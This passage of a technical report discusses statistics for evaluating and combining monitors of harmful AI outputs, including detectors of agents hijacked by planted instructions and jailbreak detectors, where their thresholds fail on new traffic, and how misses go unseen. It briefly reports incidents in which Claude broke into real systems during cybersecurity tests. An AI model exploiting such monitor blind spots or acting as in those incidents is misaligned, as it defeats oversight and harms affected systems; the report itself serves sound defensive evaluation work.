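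A combination can look better because it flags more outputs, as the either-flag rule did when phi was 0.5. Lowering the threshold of a single detector would have given half of that rule's gain in TPR.

The comparison should also hold compute equal. If A and B are prompted models that use about the same compute, the natural baseline for the pair is the average of two runs of A. Suppose a fifth of the variance in A's scores within each class is random variation between runs. Two runs of A then correlate at 0.8, and their average catches 16% of harmful outputs at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 14% for one run. Averaging A with B at a correlation of 0.5 catches 22%, so about 2.5 of the 8 points gained could have come from just running A twice. If the second detector is a probe that uses almost no compute, the fair baseline is a single run of A.

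The baseline should also be the better of the two detectors. Gao compared three monitors on the 762 requests left after removing duplicates of the training data. One used only observable information, one used the model's activations, and a joint monitor used both. The thresholds were meant to keep the FPR below 5%.

| Monitor | AUC | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable information | 0.907 | 3.3% | 62.3% |
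| Activations | 0.942 | 1.8% | 70.7% |
| Joint | 0.943 | 2.1% | 70.7% |

The joint monitor's detection rate was 8.3 points higher than the observable monitor's (95% interval 4.9 to 11.7), and its false positive rate was lower. But the activation monitor alone caught exactly as many harmful outputs, with slightly fewer false positives. The gain came from using the activation monitor in place of the observable one, and combining the two added nothing at this threshold.

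### Why the AUC can pick the wrong detector

This example compares monitor A with a new monitor, D. Scores for benign outputs follow a standard normal distribution on both monitors. Scores for harmful outputs have mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on A, and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 on D. Monitor D might give very high scores to some kinds of harmful output and miss others.

For D, the difference between a random harmful score and a random benign one has mean 3 and variance 4 + 1 = 5. Its AUC is therefore Φ(3/√5) = 0.910, slightly below A's 0.921. At an FPR of 0.1%, however, the threshold is 3.090, and D's TPR is

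1 − Φ((3.090 − 3)/2) = 0.48.

A catches 14% at the same FPR. In the deployment, choosing by AUC would mean catching 14 harmful outputs instead of 48, with the same 1,000 false alarms.

The two ROC curves cross at an FPR of 16%, where both monitors catch 84% of harmful outputs. D catches more at every lower FPR, and A catches more at every higher one. A has the higher AUC because most of the area lies to the right of the crossing, where either monitor would raise more than 159,000 false alarms in the deployment. FPRs below 1% make up only 1% of the horizontal axis, so the shape of the curve there can change the AUC by at most 0.01.

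Combining detectors can raise the AUC while lowering the TPR at a low FPR. Averaging the scores of A and B had this effect at an FPR of 0.1% when the two detectors shared false alarms but not misses.

*Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026), which tests detectors of machine-written text, reports an extreme case. On randomly contaminated texts, one detector had an average AUC of 0.427, worse than guessing. But over FPRs from 0% to 5%, its average TPR was 10.4%, about four times what guessing would achieve.

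### Partial AUC and TPR at a fixed FPR

The partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve over a chosen range of FPR. Dividing it by the width of the range gives the average TPR over that range, which is easier to interpret. A logarithmic FPR axis gives equal weight to the ranges from 0.1% to 1% and from 1% to 10%. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) evaluates probes by the partial AUC with a logarithmic axis, because the ordinary AUC hides performance at low FPRs and the TPR at a single FPR is often too noisy.

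| Measure | Monitor A | Monitor D |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.921 | 0.910 |
| Average TPR, FPR from 0.1% to 10%, logarithmic axis | 40% | 64% |
| Average TPR, FPR from 0% to 1% | 26% | 57% |
| TPR at an FPR of 1% | 37% | 63% |
| TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | 14% | 48% |

Partial areas are comparable only if they cover the same FPR range and use the same scaling. McClish's scaling, which the statistics program MedCalc offers, runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. Between FPRs of 0% and 1%, monitor A's curve gives a raw partial AUC of 0.0026, an average TPR of 26% or a McClish score of 0.63, depending on the scaling.

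These measures have more sampling error than the AUC because they use less of the data. With 100 harmful outputs and unlimited benign ones, the standard error is 0.013 for A's AUC and 3.4 percentage points for its TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. If the developer has only 10,000 benign outputs, the threshold depends on the ten highest benign scores, which adds an error of about 2 points and brings the total for the TPR to about 4.

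The extra noise makes real gains harder to confirm. Averaging A and B at a correlation of 0.5 raises the AUC by 0.027 and the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% by 8 points. With 100 harmful outputs, the AUC gain is about 3.5 times its standard error, but the TPR gain is only about 2.3 times its own. The AUC is the more sensitive measure here because the combination is better at every FPR. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues note in *A non-parametric method for the comparison of partial areas under ROC curves* that comparing whole areas loses sensitivity when the curves cross.

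The result can also depend on the range of FPRs chosen. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns of this, and *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes an example in which McClish compared readings of CT scans with and without the patient's clinical history. The difference was statistically significant at an FPR of exactly 10% but not over the range from 0% to 10%. A developer who tries several ranges and reports the most favourable one adds another optimistic bias, so it is best to fix the range before seeing any results.

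Comparing detectors at the same FPR is a simplification. If the developer can state how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, each detector should run at its own best threshold. Halpern, Albert and colleagues (1996), in *Comparison of Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves*, compared medical tests this way. For one prevalence and one weighting of misses against false alarms, two ultrasound measures of a narrowed kidney artery had their best thresholds at FPRs of 14% and 6%.

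The same method works for monitors A and D. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, A does best at an FPR of 1.6%, with the loss of about 72,000 calculated earlier. D does best at an FPR of 0.7%, where it catches 61 harmful outputs and has a loss of about 46,000. Halpern and colleagues ignored the cost of running the tests, but considered this acceptable only if the tests cost about the same. To compare a pair of monitors with a single monitor, the developer would add the cost of running the second monitor to the pair's loss.

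### Ties and coarse scales

ROC curves from ordinal scores have gaps, because all outputs with the same score cross the threshold together. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, describe three ways to draw the curve across a gap. The program can count the tied harmful items first, count the tied benign items first, or join the two ends with a straight line. For Hanley and McNeil's CT reader, these choices give AUCs of 0.946, 0.841 and 0.893. If the software handles ties differently for two detectors, it can therefore create a difference in AUC larger than most real gains.

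A straight line between neighboring ROC points is the usual choice, but it assumes random tie-breaking, which few developers would use. Without random tie-breaking, a monitor that scores from 1 to 10 may have no threshold near the target FPR. *What is the ROC Curve?*, a review for radiologists, notes that scales with five or six categories are common but recommends as many categories as possible.

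Adding two scores from 1 to 10 gives totals from 2 to 20, which is 19 levels instead of 10. The pair can therefore look better than one detector partly because its scale is finer.

To see how large this effect can be, suppose monitors A and B each give their top score of 10 to any output whose hidden score for that monitor is above 2.326. Each monitor then gives a 10 to 1% of benign outputs. Suppose also that the two hidden scores have a correlation of 0.5 in both classes. At an FPR of 0.1%, A alone can flag only a random tenth of the outputs it scores 10. Flagging every output with a combined score of 20 would give an FPR of 0.13%, so the pair can flag a random 77% of those outputs at the same 0.1% FPR. The table compares the resulting TPRs with those from continuous scores.

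| Scores | A alone | A and B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, top score covering 1% of benign outputs | 4% | 17% | 13 points |
| Continuous | 14% | 22% | 8 points |

With whole-number scores, adding the second monitor, B, gains 13 points because B's score helps show which of the outputs that A scored 10 are harmful. A finer score from A alone would provide 10 of those 13 points, so the developer may be able to get most of the gain without running B.

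One way to separate the two effects is to give the single monitor a finer score. A developer who has access to the probability that the monitor assigns to each possible score can use the probability-weighted average instead of the most likely score. The most likely score is the same whether the monitor assigns 90% or 55% probability to a 9, a loss of information that *TrustJudge* (2025) analyses formally. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the weighted average consistently outperformed the most likely score, which produced the most ties of all the methods tested. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that scores based on the full distribution usually did better. The advantage shrinks if the monitor reasons step by step first, because it then tends to put nearly all the probability on one score.

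Another way to control for the combination's finer scale is to run A twice and add the scores, which also equalizes compute. This sum has up to 19 levels, like the combination, as long as A's score varies between runs. If A always gives the same score, the sum has only ten levels and the comparison no longer controls for the finer scale.

A developer who can do neither can still compare the detectors at FPRs where A has a threshold. In the example, that means an FPR of 1%, at which A catches 37% without random tie-breaking. A's coarse scale doesn't put it at a disadvantage there, but the comparison can't show what would happen at 0.1%. Adding small random numbers to A's scores would not help, because it would create more levels without adding information and would only trace the straight line.

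### Testing the difference on the same items

An unusually easy set of harmful outputs raises the measured performance of both detectors. Because the luck is shared, the difference between them is more certain than either figure alone. Hanley and McNeil (1983), in *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves*, took this into account with the formula

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂),

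where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two AUCs and r is the correlation between them. They provided a table for finding r from the correlations between the ratings, on the assumption that the scores are normally distributed.

With 100 harmful outputs, the AUCs of monitor A and of the average of A and B have standard errors of 0.013 and 0.010, and their correlation r is about 0.8. The standard error of the difference is then 0.008, and the gain of 0.027 is statistically significant. Treating the two AUCs as independent would give a standard error of 0.016, and the gain would not be significant. Two separate test sets would each need about 4.5 times as many harmful outputs to give the same precision.

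DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, removed the assumption of normality. For each harmful output, their method finds the share of benign outputs that it outscores under each detector, with ties counting half. The average of these shares is the AUC. Let d be the difference between the two detectors' shares for one harmful output. Similarly, let e be the difference between the shares of harmful outputs that outscore a given benign output. Then

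variance of the AUC difference = variance of d / number of harmful outputs + variance of e / number of benign outputs.

The test statistic is the AUC difference divided by the square root of this variance, and it is compared with a standard normal distribution. The method handles ties, so it suits ordinal scores, but it tests only the full AUC.

The paired bootstrap works for any measure, including the partial AUC and the TPR at a fixed FPR. The developer resamples the harmful and benign outputs, keeping both detectors' scores for each output together. For each sample, a program resets both thresholds to give the chosen FPR and records the difference in TPR. The middle 95% of several thousand differences gives an interval. The interval is less reliable at very low FPRs, because the same few high-scoring benign outputs appear in nearly every sample.

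If both thresholds were fixed in advance on other data, McNemar's test is simpler. It uses only the outputs on which the combination and the single monitor disagree. For example, if the combination catches 12 of 100 harmful outputs that the single monitor missed, and misses 4 that the single monitor caught, its TPR is 8 percentage points higher. If the two were equally good, each would be equally likely to be right in any of the 16 disagreements. The chance that the combination would be right in 12 or more of them is 3.8%, and doubling it to allow for a difference in either direction gives p = 0.08.

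A gain of 8 points on 100 harmful outputs is therefore only weak evidence, even though averaging A and B would give about that gain at a correlation of 0.5. A common approximation to McNemar's test gives p = 0.046 for the same counts, so the developer should choose which version to use in advance. The exact version is easy to calculate and better for such small numbers. With 200 harmful outputs and disagreements of 24 to 8, the exact p would be 0.007.

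Running the same test on benign outputs checks whether the false alarms differ. A result of p = 0.08 on harmful outputs is little evidence that the combination is better if it also raised twice as many false alarms as the single detector.

### When a fitted combination contains the single detector

Developers often fit a logistic regression to the scores from A and B and compare its AUC with A's on the same data. The two models are nested, meaning that setting B's weight to zero in the larger model leaves the model that uses only A. *Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models* (Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino, 2012) showed that DeLong's test fails in this situation because, if B adds nothing, the test statistic doesn't follow the normal distribution that the test assumes.

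Seshan, Gonen and Begg (2011), in *Comparing ROC Curves Derived From Regression Models*, give two reasons. First, the sign of B's weight is fitted to the data, so the measured AUC usually rises even if B is useless, whereas the test assumes it would fall half the time. Second, all the combined scores depend on the same estimated weights, so they aren't independent, and the test's variance estimate is wrong. In one simulation with a useless second marker, the test statistic had a mean of 0.35 and a variance of 0.23, instead of 0 and 1.

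DeLong's test reports too few gains, even though it is biased towards a rise in AUC, because the variance matters more than the bias. At the 5% level, it should find a false gain in 250 of 5,000 simulations, but it typically found one in only 1. It also missed real gains. With 500 people and two weak, independent markers, it detected the second marker's contribution 39% of the time, while a Wald test, which checks whether the marker's weight in the regression differs from zero, detected it 91% of the time. Doubling the sample from 250 to 500 did not fix the problem.

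Demler and colleagues recommend testing only the weight of the added detector and, if it is significant, reporting the change in AUC with a confidence interval. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* also advises against requiring both the weight and the change in AUC to be significant, since this makes real improvements harder to detect. The weight test can give too many false positives in small samples. In *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013) simulated 16 markers with 30 patients and 60 healthy people, and the Wald test gave false positives 7.8% of the time instead of 5%. A significant weight also doesn't show that the combination catches more harmful outputs at an FPR of 0.1%, because outputs far from the threshold largely determine the fit.

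Researchers disagree about whether separate test data solves the problem. Chen and colleagues, at the US Food and Drug Administration, point out that DeLong's test was designed to compare two fixed models on new data. Used that way, it had a false-positive rate close to 5% with as few as 50 cases in each class. Seshan and colleagues object that the test is still invalid on separate data. Even if B is useless, its fitted weight is never exactly zero, so the combination adds noise to A's score and its true AUC is lower than A's. Testing whether the AUCs are equal is therefore not the same as testing whether B is useless.

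Both points are correct. A scientist who wants to know whether B adds any information should test B's weight. A developer about to deploy a particular combination should use DeLong's test on separate data to check whether it beats A. The test is also valid for a plain average of A and B if the developer chose equal weights in advance, because then nothing is fitted.

### The dispute over precision-recall curves

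A precision-recall curve plots PPV against TPR. Unlike the ROC curve, it changes with prevalence, and many researchers recommend it for rare events.

Saito and Rehmsmeier support this with a simulation. At one threshold, a detector catches 500 of 1,000 positive items. With 1,000 negative items, it raises 160 false alarms and its PPV is about 75%, but with 10,000 negative items, it raises 1,600 and its PPV is about 25%. The ROC curve is the same in both cases. In another of their simulations, two detectors have the same AUC of 0.8, but one is much better among the highest-scoring items and has a clearly better precision-recall curve.

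They found similar conflicts in real data when they retested programs that search genomes for microRNA genes. In a set where 0.8% of the candidates were real, the program with the highest AUC, 0.886, had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.054. Another program had a lower AUC, 0.772, but nearly twice the area under the precision-recall curve, 0.106.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the claim that the precision-recall area is generally better for comparing models when one class is rare. They found this claim in 424 papers, 167 of which cited no source for it. To show how the two areas differ, they write both as averages over thresholds placed at the score of each harmful item:

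AUC = 1 − average of FPR

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR / share of all items flagged).

Dividing by the share flagged gives more weight to false alarms at high thresholds. Suppose the highest-scoring output in the deployment is benign and the second highest is harmful. Swapping them raises the precision-recall area by 0.005. Swapping a similar pair around rank 100,000 raises it by less than a billionth. Both swaps raise the AUC by the same amount, one divided by the number of harmful-benign pairs. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two areas should depend on which mistakes matter, and that rarity alone isn't enough to decide it.

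They also prove that, under certain conditions, the precision-recall area favours improvements in groups where positives are more common. In one simulation, selecting models by precision-recall area improved detection in a group with 5% prevalence and worsened it in a group with 1% prevalence. Tests on real datasets gave mixed results when the groups had similar prevalences and supported the claim more clearly when the prevalences differed more. Selecting AI monitors this way could improve detection of a common kind of harm while neglecting a rare one.

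The two papers are more compatible than they seem. Saito and Rehmsmeier show that the precision-recall plot makes it easy to see what share of alarms are false. McDermott and colleagues accept that such curves can be useful for communication, but they criticize the area under the precision-recall curve as a general way to rank models. At a known prevalence, every point on the ROC curve corresponds to a point on the precision-recall curve, so the precision-recall plot adds no information about the detector.

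McDermott and colleagues recommend the precision-recall area when false positives have serious consequences and fairness between groups isn't a concern, and the AUC when misses have serious consequences, because thresholds will then be low. Monitoring for rare harm doesn't fit either case well, because misses may have very serious consequences but limited review capacity still requires a high threshold. The TPR at the highest tolerable FPR is a more direct measure of what the developer needs than either area.

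A developer who reports the precision-recall area has to calculate it at the deployment's prevalence. On a test set where half the outputs are harmful, monitors A and D have areas of 0.92 and 0.93. At a prevalence of 0.01%, the areas are about 0.009 and 0.32. Discarding harmful examples to match the lower prevalence wastes data. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* weights the examples instead. Its earlier method, which discarded them, gave an interval 2.46 times as wide for one detector.

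For ordinal scores, joining the points on a precision-recall plot with straight lines gives the wrong PPV between them. Suppose a threshold of 10 catches 10 harmful outputs with 100 false alarms, and a threshold of 9 catches 30 with 10,000. The PPVs are 9.1% and 0.3%, so a straight line gives a PPV of 4.7% at the midpoint. But flagging all the 10s and a random half of the 9s would catch 20 harmful outputs with 5,050 false alarms, a PPV of 0.4%.

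Weighting also can't make up for a test set that is too small to contain false alarms at strict thresholds. Monitor D reaches a PPV of 50% at an FPR of about 0.003%, and much of its precision-recall area comes from thresholds at least that strict. A test set of 10,000 benign outputs would produce, on average, 0.3 false alarms at that threshold.

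## Estimating the gain in deployment

A statistically significant gain in TPR can still be too small to justify the cost of the second detector, and it can disappear on the developer's own traffic. To judge the gain, the developer has to convert it into harmful outputs caught, false alarms and costs, then check those numbers on live outputs, most of which nobody reads.

### Counts for one million outputs

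The table gives the expected counts for monitor A and for the average of A and B, at an FPR of 0.1% and a correlation of 0.5 in both classes.

| | Monitor A | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs caught | 13.8 | 21.7 |
| Harmful outputs missed | 86.2 | 78.3 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| PPV | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Flags read per harmful output found | 74 | 47 |

Adding monitor B lets reviewers catch 57% more harmful outputs for almost the same work, but 98% of the alerts are still false. A report should include both figures. Readers would probably expect most alerts to be real if they saw only the gain, and they might drop monitor B if they saw only the share of false alerts.

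If one output in 1,000 were harmful, B would still raise catches by 57%, and the PPV would rise from 12% to 18%.

On average, the combination catches about 10 harmful outputs that A misses and misses 2 that A catches, for a net gain of eight. It also replaces about 630 of A's 1,000 false alarms with new ones. Because there are only 100 harmful outputs, chance could easily make the net gain in a single deployment anywhere from 1 to 15.

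### What an extra catch costs

Suppose that running monitor B costs a tenth of a cent per output and that reviewing each flagged output costs $2 in reviewer time. Running B on all the outputs then costs $1,000. At a correlation of 0.5, this catches 7.9 more harmful outputs, at about $126 each.

The developer could instead spend the same $1,000 on reviewing 500 more outputs flagged by A. Lowering A's threshold enough to flag them would raise its FPR to 0.15% and the number of harmful outputs it catches from 13.8 to 16.6.

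| Use of $1,000 | Extra catches | Cost per extra catch |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor B, correlation 0 | 26 | $39 |
| Monitor B, correlation 0.5 | 7.9 | $126 |
| Monitor B, correlation 0.8 | 2.5 | $400 |
| 500 more reviews of A's flags | 2.9 | $350 |

At these prices, B is the better purchase if its correlation with A is below about 0.78. The residuals of some Claude judges correlated that strongly in Apollo Research's tests.

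The comparison also works without dollar prices. At a correlation of 0.5, reviewers would have to read about 2,730 flags to catch 21.7 harmful outputs with A alone, compared with 1,020 using both detectors. B is therefore worth running if running it a million times costs less than about 1,700 reviews.

There are cheaper ways to use a second detector. Running B only on the 10% of outputs that A finds most suspicious keeps nearly all the extra catches and lowers their cost to about $13 each. A probe could cost even less. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes perform better than language-model monitors at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. At that ratio, a probe would process the million outputs for about 10 cents, and even the 2.5 extra catches at a correlation of 0.8 would be worth having. (The developer would still have to train and maintain the probe.)

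These figures assume that reviewers recognize every harmful output they read. If they recognized 80%, B's extra catches would fall from 7.9 to 6.4. Reviewing A's 500 extra flags might lose a larger share of its benefit, because only about 0.6% of them would be harmful and people tend to overlook rare targets. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did.

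### Detectors of hijacked agents

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (October 2026) contains the most thorough conversion of this kind for real detectors. In the paper, an attacker hijacks an agent by planting instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The detectors score a record of the agent's tool calls after the session ends, and an alert sends the session to an analyst.

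The researchers first audited eleven published evaluations. In the test sets that contained both normal and anomalous examples, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the examples, and no evaluation varied that share. Only four evaluations reported a measure that doesn't depend on a single threshold, and six didn't report a test on data from a second source.

They ran their own tests on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic sessions in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. The main test pool held 831 attacked sessions and 825 harmless ones. Of the harmless sessions, 225 were "hard negatives", which are difficult to tell from attacks.

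One detector was a logistic regression that used which tools the agent called and ten features of its behaviour, such as session length. Its AUC was 0.879. With its threshold set to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data, it had a TPR of 77.1% and an FPR of 19.2% on the test data. If 2% of sessions were attacked, 1,000 sessions would produce about 15 correct alerts and 188 false ones, so the PPV would be 7.6%.

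To compare detectors over all thresholds, the researchers calculated a prevalence-weighted average precision, a version of the precision-recall area for a chosen prevalence. It adds up one term for each threshold, from the strictest down:

weighted precision = sum over thresholds of (increase in TPR at this threshold × PPV at this threshold and the chosen prevalence).

Weighted precision is 1 if every attack scores higher than every harmless session, and close to the prevalence if the scores are random. For the logistic regression, it was 0.52 at a prevalence of 10%, 0.23 at 2% and 0.16 at 1%. A neural network that took the sequence of tool calls as input had an AUC of 0.936 and, at a prevalence of 2%, a weighted precision of 0.38.

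### The mix of benign items

At its fixed threshold, the logistic regression flagged 11.8% of the ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of the hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its PPV would be 11.7% if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. The PPV of 7.6% applies to a pool in which 27% of the harmless sessions were hard negatives, a share that came from the benchmark's design rather than from real traffic.

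The overall FPR is an average of the FPRs for each kind of benign output, weighted by how common each kind is. When the overall FPR is low, a rare kind with a high FPR can raise it substantially. Suppose crime fiction makes up one benign output in 200, and the average of A and B flags 20% of it but only 0.1% of everything else. False alarms in the deployment then double to about 2,000, and the PPV falls from 2.1% to 1.1%. The extra false alarms would not appear in a test set without crime fiction.

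### Thresholds that fail on new traffic

The researchers also trained detectors on four of AgentDrift's domains and tested them on the fifth, where all the tools were new. The logistic regression's FPR rose from between 12% and 32% to between 50% and 72% when the test domain was left out of its training data. Detectors that rely on tool names fail partly because their inputs in a new domain were absent from training, but a detector without this weakness also did worse in new domains. Its FPR rose from 0.1% on the ordinary test set to 10.6% in one new domain, and its TPR fell to 34.5% in another.

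The gain from combining the two kinds of information also became a loss when the tools were new. With familiar tools, adding the tool calls to the behavioural features raised the AUC from 0.830 to 0.879. When the researchers hid all the tool names at test time, the combination's AUC fell to 0.787, below that of the behavioural features alone. The combination and the behavioural features alone performed about equally when roughly half of the tool calls used familiar tools. Blanking out the tool information in part of the training data removed most of this loss.

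The detectors transferred even less well to a different benchmark. None of those trained on AgentDrift ranked recorded sessions from AgentDojo better than chance, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.52. AlignmentCheck, a prompted monitor trained on neither benchmark, had an AUC of 0.93 on AgentDojo. At a 2% attack rate, its PPV was 9.6% when it ran on Llama 3.3. When it ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5, its PPV was 32% on AgentDojo but only 5.4% on AgentDrift.

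The size of these failures may not carry over to real agents. One generator produced all of AgentDrift, and its templates give attacked and harmless sessions different wording, so a detector that used only the text had an AUC of 0.999. Making every tool new is an extreme change, and a similar test within AgentDojo didn't consistently reproduce the reversal. The AgentDojo data contained only 392 harmless sessions, and one model produced 81% of the successful attacks.

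The study also can't show how the detectors would perform at much lower prevalences, because 825 harmless sessions are too few to confirm a very low false positive rate.

Evidence that thresholds fail also comes from ordinary chats, which are a less artificial test. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to ignore its safety training. It set thresholds for an FPR of 5% on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On real users' harmless prompts from ToxicChat, one detector's FPR was between 12% and 27%, depending on which model's activations it read. Its threshold was set on only 200 prompts, but thresholds set on equally small samples of real prompts gave a lower FPR, so sample size doesn't explain the gap.

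Resetting the thresholds on real prompts brought the FPR back to about 5% but also lowered the TPR. For a probe on Llama 2, the average TPR over twelve kinds of attack fell from 95.4% to 70.5%. Much of the probe's apparent performance came from running at a higher FPR than intended. One detector's TPR for one kind of attack rose from 11% to 100% as its FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. A small threshold error could therefore create or erase the whole gain from a second detector.

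TPRs may transfer even less well than FPRs. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen detectors of planted instructions on three benchmarks. At an FPR of 1%, the best detector on one benchmark caught 95% of the attacks there and 2% on another. Between the two benchmarks built from agents' tool outputs, the detectors' ranking by FPR stayed fairly stable (a rank correlation of 0.67), but their ranking by TPR did not (0.28). FPRs still have to be measured on the kind of text the detector will see in deployment, because they can vary widely between kinds of text. One detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary emails and 30.1% of harmless tool outputs.

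If traffic changed slightly, so that benign outputs scored 0.2 standard deviations higher on both monitors A and B than in testing, the combination's false alarms would rise from 1,000 to about 2,100. The developer would notice this quickly, because the number of alerts would double.

### Misses that nobody sees

A fall in the TPR is much harder to notice. Reviewers who read only flagged outputs can estimate the PPV, and also the FPR because nearly all outputs are benign. But they can't estimate the TPR, because they don't know how many harmful outputs the detectors missed. If they find 22 harmful outputs, those could be 22% of 100 or 2.2% of 1,000.

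Reviewers can still measure the relative gain from a second detector by reading everything that detector A would flag on its own and everything that the combination flags. They would find about 14 harmful outputs in the first set and 22 in the second. The ratio of the TPRs is 22/14, or about 1.57, because both TPRs have the same unknown denominator, the total number of harmful outputs. Reviewers would need to read about 1,650 outputs, since the two sets of false alarms overlap only partly.

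It is tempting to estimate the total from how often the two detectors catch the same outputs, as ecologists estimate a fish population by catching, marking and recatching fish. If A's and B's catches were independent, then

total harmful = catches by A × catches by B / catches by both.

At a correlation of 0.5, A and B each catch 13.8 of the 100 harmful outputs, and both catch the same 5.1, so the formula gives a total of only 37. When detectors miss the same outputs, the formula underestimates how many harmful outputs there are.

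Checking random unflagged outputs avoids this bias but rarely finds a miss. Only one unflagged output in about 12,800 is a miss, so a check of 3,000 would find none 79% of the time, and the developer would then estimate a TPR of 100%. If the check found one miss, it would represent 333 misses in the whole deployment, and the estimated TPR would be 6%. The estimated number of misses is correct on average, but the estimated TPR averages about 80%, while the true value is 22%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), on document searches, explains that this kind of estimate is biased because it is a ratio.

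Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients, of whom 100 have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of these 100 patients and find cancer in 50. They biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in 5. Counting only the patients with biopsies gives a TPR of 50/55, or 91%. The usual correction scales the biopsy results up to the full size of each group. This gives an estimated 67 cancers among patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, so the TPR is 67/117, or 57%.

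That correction depends heavily on a few cases. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers, the corrected TPR would have been 77%, or 87% if they had found one. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening 5,000 people with a test whose true AUC was 0.75, checking about 10% of them. The corrected AUC was usually between 0.58 and 0.86, a range as wide as a fully checked study of 100 people would give.

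### Sampling by score

Unflagged outputs with high scores are more likely to be misses than those with low scores. The table groups the deployment's outputs into bands by their combined score from A and B, at a correlation of 0.5. Each band covers a range of the benign scores, starting with the highest.

| Band of benign scores | Outputs | Harmful outputs | One harmful output in |
|---|---|---|---|
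| Top 0.1% (flagged) | 1,022 | 21.7 | 47 |
| Next 0.9% | 9,027 | 27.6 | 330 |
| Next 9% | 90,027 | 35.5 | 2,500 |
| Lowest 90% | 899,925 | 15.2 | 59,000 |

A developer can sample the higher bands more heavily and weight the results to correct for it, as Pinterest does when it estimates prevalence. Dobi and colleagues add a small constant to every risk score so that even the lowest-scoring items can be selected. When they made the score less informative in a simulation, the confidence interval widened by up to 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value.

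Score-weighted sampling is less effective for finding misses, because most misses have unremarkable scores. With 3,000 labels, random sampling would estimate the number of misses with a standard error of about 161, when the true number is 78. Dividing the labels optimally among the three unflagged bands would reduce the standard error only to about 109. A score from a third detector might help more, provided that it doesn't miss the same outputs as A and B. That score would probably be imperfect, because neural networks often give poorly calibrated probabilities, particularly for rare categories (*Low-Shot Validation*, 2021).

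Reviewers can get an upper limit on the TPR, but not an estimate of it, by using all 3,000 labels on the band just below the threshold. They will find about 9 of the band's 28 misses. The standard error is then about 7, which is small enough to show that the TPR is probably below 60%.

### Planted cases

Developers can also insert known harmful outputs into the traffic and count how many the system catches. With 200 planted cases, a TPR of 22% has a 95% interval of about ±6 points, far narrower than labeling 3,000 randomly sampled outputs can give. The estimate is biased if the planted cases are easier or harder to detect than real ones.

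Airports do this by adding pictures of guns and bombs to X-ray images of baggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) studied an airport where security officers caught 88% of these planted threats. Fifty-one officers rated 600 of the images, and by their ratings 34% contained visible artifacts or unrealistic scenarios, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Even if officers had caught all of those, they would still have caught about 82% of the rest. These flaws therefore inflated the rate by at most 6 points, but nobody knows how closely even the realistic images resemble what an attacker would pack.

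Planting cases also makes threats more common, which may keep reviewers more alert. That is useful, but the measured rate would then apply only while the planting continues.

Planted cases need labels so staff can exclude them from the counts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a scan that flagged 1,197 chats as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to provoke harmful replies. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Counting every flag as misuse would have been badly wrong, and reading the flagged chats couldn't show what the scan had missed.

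### Later incident reports

Some missed harmful outputs become known later, when a user complains or an outside organization reports damage. These cases overrepresent harm that somebody noticed and wanted to report. People who got the harmful help they asked for have little reason to complain. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and measured prevalence.

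The standard of proof also differs between unflagged outputs, which are identified as harmful through incident reports, and flagged outputs, which reviewers check. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* calls this differential verification and notes that it can bias results in either direction. If few misses lead to a report, the TPR will look too high. It will look too low if investigators search hard for misses after an incident but nobody rechecks the flagged outputs that reviewers dismissed.

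Reports can take months to arrive. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. That search overlooked some transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, surfaced only in August. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage escalated 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents and no others as severe.

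Anthropic also tested its monitors on the known incidents. Its cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three original incidents, and another set of classifiers would have blocked two. Such tests are useful for finding specific weaknesses, but three cases are too few to estimate the TPR precisely. A monitor with a TPR of only 37% would catch all three about 5% of the time.

### Figures to report

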